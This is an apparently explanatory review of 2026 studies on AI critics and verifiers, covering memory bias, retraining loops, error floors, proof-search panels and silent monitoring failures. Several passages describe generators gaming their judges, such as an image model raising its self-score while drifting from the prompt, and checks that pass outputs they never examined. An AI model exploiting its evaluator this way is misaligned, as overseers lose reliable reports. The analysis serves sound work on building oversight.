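| Length, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (one run) | 0.00 |
| Appeals to authority, 15 runs | 0.00 |

The preference for longer text spread in only one of the three models, where it was detectable when only a fifth of the memories came from the biased evaluator. Summarizing the memories before storing them reduced the effect by 84%, probably because summaries are short. A preference for phrases such as "studies show" did not spread in any of the 15 controlled runs. It had seemed to spread in an earlier single run, but Liu could not replicate that result.

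The scale of these numbers is unclear, because the paper defines the measure as a distance between two sets of scores that lie between 0 and 1, and such a distance can't exceed 1. The stored answers also differed little in length, averaging 298 words under the biased evaluator and 290 under the unbiased one. A result of exactly zero in every run may mean that the bias never entered the memory. In at least some of the authority runs, the candidate answers all received similar scores, which would have left the evaluator with little to choose between. The study is stronger evidence that bias can spread this way than that newer models are immune to it. It also concerns style, and a preference for long answers could spread more or less easily than a false fact.

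### Training on the answers that the critic rejects

In all the experiments so far, the generator stays the same. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* also reports a loop that retrains it. The loop uses the same school mathematics problems and the same critic, GPT-4o-mini, as the earlier tests, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the generator. When the critic rejects a solution, a teacher model of comparable or greater strength supplies a replacement. The system delivers the replacement to the user and adds it to the generator's training data. The hope is that the generator learns from its mistakes and needs fewer corrections each round.

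Rajput and colleagues measured the error rate of delivered answers using both the critic and an answer key. The critic's estimate stayed near 3% in every round, while the rate measured against the answer key ranged from 14% to 32%. With a generator that received no training, the rate against the answer key stayed near 13%, so the loop made the answers worse, and the critic's estimate did not show this.

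This is because the internal figure counts an answer as wrong only if the critic rejects it, and the system has already replaced the answers the critic rejected. The remaining answers are mostly ones the critic accepts, whether or not they are right. Anyone monitoring this loop would need a sample of answers checked for correctness in some other way.

The experiment used a single training run, so the exact path from 14% to 32% could differ in another run. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, but part of it could again come from marking errors, because the worst form of training broke the format of the generator's answers.

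Training in Rajput and colleagues' loop made the generator worse every time, whether it had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and whether the teacher came from the same model family or another. The generator's own error rate rose to 100% as the training data accumulated. They suspect this happened because the rejected problems are the hardest ones and the teacher's solutions differ too much in style. PRO-Step's generator failed in a similar way when it learned from regenerated answers.

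**The error floor.** Suppose that such a loop did work. Rajput and colleagues argue that it would still leave a minimum level of error, or floor. Let *q*₀ be the generator's initial error rate and *c*₀ the critic's initial catch rate. The wrong answers fall into two groups:

- a share *q*₀*c*₀ of all answers is wrong and rejected
- a share *q*₀(1 − *c*₀) is wrong and accepted

The system trains only on corrections of the first group. If each round removes a fixed fraction of these errors, they shrink towards zero. The second group produces no corrections, so nothing pushes it down. If the teacher's replacements are always right, the error that reaches the user ends up at

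*q*₀(1 − *c*₀)

For example, a generator in the earlier static tests got 39% of hard mathematics problems wrong, and a critic accepted 42% of those wrong answers. The floor would be 0.39 × 0.42, or about 16%. These rates come from a test without training, so this is not a prediction for the school mathematics loop.

On the same assumptions, a working loop of this kind would save money without making the delivered answers more accurate. Delivered error in the first round is also *q*₀(1 − *c*₀), because the teacher already replaces every rejected answer. In the example, the generator's own error would fall from 39% to 16% and the system would call on the teacher less often, but 16% of the answers users see would be wrong throughout.

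As the generator learns to avoid the errors that the critic catches, it may also learn to avoid some that the critic misses, which would lower the floor. Training it on accepted answers as well would teach it to repeat the errors in those answers, which would raise the floor.

The floor never appeared in the real loop because that loop made the generator worse. Rajput and colleagues instead tested the idea in a simulation, where a simple classifier learned to sort inputs into ten categories over eight rounds, with 20 repetitions. The critic accepted everything in one region of the inputs, and the predicted floor was 33%.

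| Simulated loop | Delivered error at the end |
|---|---|
| No training | 33% |
| Training on corrections only | 25% |
| Training on corrections and accepted answers | 30% |
| Perfect critic, training on all items | 0% |

In the loop that ended at 25% error, the error measured through the critic was about 4.6%. An error floor was almost certain because the researchers built in a region that the critic never flags. The more informative result is that the floor was 25% instead of 33%, so general learning repaired a good part of what the critic missed. It may not repair real errors as easily.

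The simulation also tested two ways to lower the floor. Using four critics with different blind regions, and rejecting an answer if any critic flagged it, lowered the floor from 25% to 14%. Checking a random 40% of items against the truth lowered it only to 22%, because most of the checked items were ones the critic already judged reliably.

### Training for the critic's approval

The mathematics loop used the critic only to decide which answers needed correcting. A system can also train the generator directly to raise the critic's score, which can reward outputs that exploit the critic's weak points. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) trained Scale-RAE, a model that both generates and interprets images, to produce images that the model itself judged to match the user's description.

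The self-score rose in all five training runs, while ratings from three separate models trained on human preferences fell. Scores also fell on GenEval, a benchmark that tests whether an image contains what the description specifies. The images still looked good, but their content drifted from the description. In one example, a white truck became a van.

To find the cause, Chen and Pan ran the training with either a fixed judge or one that shared weights with the generator. In the second case, training changed both the judge and the generator. GenEval scores fell by 7.6 points with the fixed judge and by 9.4 with the shared one. The first result shows that a generator can learn to exploit a judge that never changes. The shared judge also got worse, with its ranking score on a fixed set of good and bad images dropping from 0.812 to 0.630, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

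The problem depended on what the judge measured. When the score was instead based on how well the model could remove noise from its own image, GenEval changed by no more than 0.3 points, but the images became less varied.

A fixed judge also becomes less useful as the generator's images move away from its early ones. The judge's rank correlation with the outside ratings dropped from 0.76 to 0.18 during training. Retraining the judge on new images that it had labeled itself restored only part of the agreement. The recovery was weaker each time, with the peak correlation falling from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

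Training a generator on outputs that a critic has accepted can raise the approval rate while lowering accuracy. The generator learns to produce more of the errors the critic misses, which changes the critic's error rates.

Training with a judge that was fixed after a short warm-up lowered the GenEval score from 0.495 to 0.449. When the outside models also scored one image in sixteen, training raised the score to 0.544 instead. The full method also had the judge score noisier versions of each image and sent the most suspicious images for outside scoring. It reached 0.602, compared with 0.560 when a separate large model scored every image. The results had the same order for a second image generator, Show-o2, whose score fell from 0.730 to 0.694 without outside scores and rose to 0.792 with the full method.

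## Records from complete working systems

In most experiments so far, the critic returned a usable verdict. In a working system, a critic can also time out, return unreadable text or never run, and the surrounding software needs a rule for handling the missing verdict. Traces, which are logs of every model call, search and verdict in a run, record these events and what the system did after a warning.

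Causes are harder to isolate in a trace than in an experiment. Builders often change a working system's model, prompts, tools and critic together, and they seldom run the same tasks without the critic for comparison. Most of the published records come from the builders, and an incident report exists only if someone noticed the incident.

### A spreadsheet critic with an outside calculation

The July 2026 study of Leni, the business-analysis product, is a company's evaluation of its own product, and Dastidar is the company's founder and chief executive. It is still useful because it counts what the critic did on each task. The spreadsheet test had 400 editing tasks, and a task counted as solved only if every cell in the answer area was right. Claude Opus 4.6 edited and saved each workbook, and then a checking loop ran:

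1. **Recalculate.** LibreOffice, an ordinary spreadsheet program, works out every formula in the saved file.
2. **Read back.** Separate code loads the resulting values.
3. **Compare.** A trained critic with about 4 billion parameters compares those values with the user's instructions.
4. **Correct.** If the critic flags a discrepancy, Claude makes a targeted fix and the critic checks again, for at most two rounds.

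The recalculation matters because Claude edits the file with software that writes formulas but doesn't compute them, so Claude never sees the results and couldn't learn them by rereading its formulas. The loop rescued six workbooks. In most of them, a formula gave a different result in LibreOffice than Claude had assumed, or a stored value didn't match the recalculated one. Recalculation can't show that Claude misread the instructions and summed the wrong column, so catching that kind of error depends on the critic's judgement.

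The full system solved 91.25% of the tasks, 11 points more than Claude's 80.25% with a minimal prompt. Better prompts and scaffolding (the code that gives a model its tools and organizes its work) accounted for 9.5 of those points. The other 1.5 came from the six workbooks that the checking loop rescued. The 9.5 points are less certain because the 80.25% comes from a public leaderboard, not a run under Leni's conditions.

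The loop ran on 397 tasks, with these results:

| | Workbook correct | Workbook wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepted | 357 | 32 |
| Critic flagged | 0 | 8 (6 repaired) |

The catch rate of 0.20 (8 of 40 wrong workbooks) and the fix rate of 0.75 (6 of those 8) mentioned earlier come from these counts. With only 8 workbooks caught, the true fix rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. Dastidar notes that the gain agrees with the chain formula, but this doesn't test the formula, because the formula's inputs come from the same counts.

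Dastidar observed no case in which a false alarm damaged a correct workbook. However, Claude changed its workbook and went into a second round on 26 tasks, while the table has only 8 flags. The study doesn't explain the other 18 second rounds, and false alarms that did no lasting harm may have caused some of them.

The critic's misses are the main limit on this loop. Catching and repairing all 32 misses would add 8 points, while repairing the two failed fixes would add 0.5. Dastidar has not yet sorted the misses by cause, so they could come from poor comparison or from instructions that both models misunderstood.

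**Swapping the critic.** Rescues fell from six to two when Claude judged its own workbooks. Dastidar attributes the drop to a model's tendency to rationalize values it has just written. If so, outside evidence is not enough unless the critic acts on it.

This was a single internal run, and chance could easily explain a difference of four rescues. The swap also changed two things, because the small critic had not written the workbooks and was specially trained for the task. Testing a large model from another company would have helped separate these explanations, but Leni did not do so. A similar swap in Leni's premise checker, which looks for false assumptions in a question, reduced correct rejections by 4 to 5 points. That agrees with the spreadsheet result but has the same weaknesses.

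### Why the web-search tasks did not isolate the critic

Leni's other large test is closer to a retrieval loop. It used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires long sequences of web searches and other tool use. A planning model divides each question into steps, and other models carry them out. The planner compares each result with the original question and can change the plan before continuing. It changed the plan on about 38% of the questions, mostly after a source had failed.

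The full system answered 75.2% of questions correctly, against about 60% for a basic version with minimal tools. Based on internal estimates, Dastidar attributes about 10 points of the gain to separating planning from execution and 4 to choosing a suitable model for each step. That leaves about 1 point for checking, or fewer than two questions.

Ordinary variation between runs is larger than that. Five of the 53 easiest questions were answered correctly in only one of the two most similar runs. The company also did not record how it selected the runs behind the lower estimates, and an earlier company report overstated the full system's score by mixing single attempts with the best of several.

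The score is also uncertain because the benchmark's answers are public, so a run could have copied them. Seven of the counted runs contained the address of a page known to carry benchmark material, and all seven gave the right answer. If all seven copied their answers, the score falls to 70.9%.

Another problem is that the planner is also the critic, so taking it out would remove both planning and checking. A test of checking alone would keep the planner but stop it from reviewing results, and would run the versions with and without review several times each.

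### A panel of critics that could not approve

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, October 2026) contains traces of a system that searches for mathematical proofs. Its agents retrieve earlier results from a library that they also fill, so the system is a closed loop with write-back. Xu, Zheng and Han ran it three times, for 186 hours in total, on an open problem about what fraction of a two-way conversation an adversary can erase before the message is lost. The answer is known to lie between 3/5 and 2/3.

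Three critics (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged each proof that an agent claimed was complete, and all three had to approve it. If a critic failed to return a readable verdict, the software recorded a non-approval. One broken critic could therefore block every proof, although each rule is sensible on its own. Requiring unanimity guards against one lenient critic, and recording a failure as a non-approval prevents an outage from letting an unchecked proof through.

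Twelve attempts reached the panel. In 10 of them, the Claude critic returned unreadable output (8 cases) or an error from its provider (2 cases), so the panel could not approve the proof, whatever it contained. The runs finished normally, and the stored results looked like unanimous rejections. Xu and colleagues suspect a fault in how the software read Claude's replies, but they have not confirmed it.

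The system announced no false proof, so in that respect it failed safely. But it would also have rejected a correct proof, and the operator had no warning. The system also sends each critic's reasons back to the agent for its next attempt, and after an outage those reasons would include an error message.

The panel was still useful. Gemini approved three attempts that GPT-5.4 rejected. Each was a purported proof that the answer was exactly 2/3, so a system with Gemini as its only critic would have reported a solution three times. No expert has examined those attempts, so GPT-5.4's rejections are not confirmed either.

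Ten of the twelve attempts came from the run in which Gemini also wrote the proofs, so at least one of the three approvals must have been for its own model's work. This fits the leniency that Jin and colleagues measured in medical models. The traces are not enough to tell whether Gemini was lenient toward its own model's work in particular or is a lenient critic in general.

The system could have avoided the deadlock by requiring at least two working critics and agreement among all that responded, since GPT-5.4 and Gemini returned a verdict every time. On these twelve attempts, that rule would have produced the same rejections, but approval would have been possible.

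*QED* (An, Ye et al., 2026) describes a proof-search system whose critics accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs. Experts in the relevant fields upheld all 17. The critics see only the problem and the finished proof. They first check that the proof addresses the original problem and that its citations are genuine, then go through the argument step by step.

In early versions, using the same model to write and check proofs led to more false acceptances. Yet GPT-5.5 seems to have both written and checked these 17 proofs, so focused checks may have partly made up for the lack of independence. Because the sample is small, up to about 16% of accepted proofs could be wrong in the long run. An and colleagues give no expert grades for the 197 rejected candidates, so the catch rate and false-alarm rate are unknown.

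### Criticism stored as established fact

The proof-search system in *VIVA LA VIDA* also had a problem with its library of lemmas, which are small proved results that later agents can reuse. After each attempt, a language model extracted lemmas from both the proofs and the critics' reviews. Of the 93 lemmas added during the runs, 24 came from reviews of attempts that the panel had rejected.

The extractor kept only statements that were asserted and proved in the text. This works for a proof but can reverse the meaning of a criticism. One review corrected a calculation in the attempt from 5/8 to 4/9, and the system stored the correction as a separate result. The calculation may have been meaningful only within the faulty argument.

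The same thing could happen in the bridge example. A critic might reject Edmund Vale as the designer by writing, "If Vale designed the Kestrel Bridge, he drew the plans before he qualified as an engineer." An extractor that drops the condition would add to the library the false claim that Vale drew the plans before he qualified, even though the critic was right.

The system filtered proofs with some care but had no similar protection against misreading a critic's output. In an earlier test, its builders had told the agent to invent eight arguments and claim success. The extractor took an average of 0.25 lemmas from each invented argument, compared with 3.82 from each genuine attempt.

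These lemmas reached later agents. Of the 1,469 answers that the library returned, 174 (11.8%) cited at least one lemma from a review. Nearly all of these answers went to the run that used GPT-5.4 to write proofs. That run never sent an attempt to the panel, so the reviews they cited came from other runs that shared the library.

The 11.8% measures only exposure, so it doesn't show that the lemmas did harm. Some were true but useless, such as the statement that any number between 3/5 and 4/5 is greater than 3/5. Others may have been harmless or even helpful. To show harm, Xu and colleagues would have to remove these lemmas, rerun the system and compare the new attempts with the old ones, much as Xiong and colleagues did when they corrected the stored outputs of a driving agent. The other 69 lemmas can't be assumed safer, because they came from attempts that no panel had approved.

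The simplest fix is to stop extracting lemmas from reviews, though that would also discard any correct mathematics they contain. The system could instead store each statement with a label such as "established while refuting attempt 7" and show the label whenever an agent retrieves the statement.

### Failures that raise no alarm

Other records from 2026 contain many failures that looked like normal operation. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyzes 22 incidents in a personal assistant that searches about 1,100 stored notes. In one, a malformed character made a request fail, and faulty logging code placed the error messages where summaries of the notes should have been. The next model turned them into an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the user received it as a routine digest. A groundedness critic might well have accepted the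 analysis, because the text the model had read was full of platform errors.

The assistant had 827 automated checks, and for months 67 of them ran empty code and passed every time. Wu discovered this by deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught. A person reading the output found about 70% of the incidents. Wu included only failures that the automated tests had missed, so this figure doesn't show that the tests are useless. Wu also added a language model to review each day's output. The model found real problems, including a fabrication, but it had bugs of its own and once reported that a complete text had been cut off.

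Checks often seem to pass an output when they find nothing in it to check. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, found 47 checks with this kind of fault in their own published collection. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citation formats that appeared in its list of genuine cases, so it passed a fabricated case in another format without examining it. After repairs, the checks rejected all 209 deliberately damaged outputs in the test set. When the researchers introduced new kinds of damage, the checks accepted 23.3% of the damaged outputs, so the first result had mostly measured how well the repairs fitted the test.

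A missing flag can be equally uninformative. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes a live service at the chipmaker Infineon that extracts values from technical datasheets. Its grounding check searches the document for the text the model quoted. The check raises a flag if the search crashes, but not if the search finishes without finding the quotation, so fabricated quotations pass just as genuine ones do.

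During development, Ye and Lin also found a model that gave correct values without ever opening the datasheet, because a formatting setting had disabled its tools. A log of tool calls exposed this, but comparing the answers with the document did not. In 100 runs, the researchers gave models either empty documents or the wrong datasheet. The models answered in only 8 runs and were wrong every time, but 6 of those answers matched the wrong datasheet. In those 6 cases, the tool log would look normal and the answer would pass a check against the retrieved text.

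In 31% of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, something flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the system changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often warnings lead to successful repairs. In a wider scan of 58 runs by one system, a provider's content filter stopped the coordinating model in 26, and in 25 of these the software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

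A critic can also run without errors and still be nearly useless. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) tested two critics for a commercial tool that decides whether a new version of a RAG system is ready for release. Each critic judged whether 1,200 answers were supported by their documents. The cheaper critic, GPT-4.1-nano, returned a valid score and a plausible explanation every time, but its ranking score was 0.603, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.783 overall, ranging from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on expert questions. An operator who checked only for malformed replies would have thought both critics were working well.

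Using a larger model doesn't solve this. In *RAGAL*, Mușetoiu (2026) used a 744-billion-parameter model to judge a support assistant's answers at a Romanian government agency against the way staff had resolved the same requests. The first instructions told the model to penalize the assistant for proposing a fix instead of carrying it out, although its designers allowed it only to propose fixes. This produced a false hallucination rate of 60%, which a person discovered by reading 20 of the verdicts. After the agency rewrote the instructions, a person judged about 76% of the first 21 new verdicts to be sound.

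### Telling an abstention from a rejection

A critic that returns no verdict has abstained, and a system that stores only "approved" or "not approved" can't represent this. The release tool that Zeloni and colleagues describe has four outcomes: release, send to a person, block, and "not evaluable". Missing evidence can never lead to release, and an unreadable verdict goes to a person without being turned into a score. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a system for testing language models on specific jobs, reports that a network outage once appeared in the results as 109 failed pieces of work. The system now labels such cases inconclusive.

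Records of the generator's refusals also need to include the passages it had when it refused, because without them an operator can't tell whether a refusal was justified. In pilot runs described in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a third of one commercial product's failures were refusals to answer even though the retrieved text contained the answer. The opposite error was more common in a Korean financial service. According to *K-FinHallu* (2026), experts confirmed 224 hallucinations and classed 65 as false acceptances, which seem to be answers the system should have declined to give, and 11 as false refusals.

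The table shows how the same event can fail safely or silently, and what an operator would need to log to tell the difference.

| Event | Safe response | Silent failure | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic times out or its reply is unreadable | Withhold the answer and report an outage | Record a rejection, or accept the answer | The raw reply, the error and how many critics voted |
| There is nothing to check | Mark the answer as not evaluable | Pass it | How many claims, citations or passages the critic examined |
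| The critic finds a false claim | Remove the claim and anything that rests on it | Change the next search but keep the claim | Where the claim is stored and what the system did with it |
| The system stores text from a critique | Keep the verdict and the rejected argument with it | Store the sentence alone | The source, the verdict and later retrievals |
| The critic's model or instructions change | Test it again on labelled answers | Assume the old error rates | The version, the full instructions and the test results |

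Withholding every answer during an outage is safe, but it makes the service unavailable, so the operator has to learn of the outage quickly. In the proof-search runs, 10 of the 36 individual reviews contained no verdict. An alert on the share of missing verdicts would probably have exposed the fault within the first few checks.

The log should also include the exact input that reached the critic. For weeks, the Romanian assistant's software cut off the beginning of long prompts without reporting an error, which removed the assistant's rules and the most relevant documents. Mușetoiu had blamed the resulting mistakes on a weak model. The same fault could remove a critic's instructions for judging an answer, or the passage that contradicts the answer, and the critic might still return a well-formed verdict.
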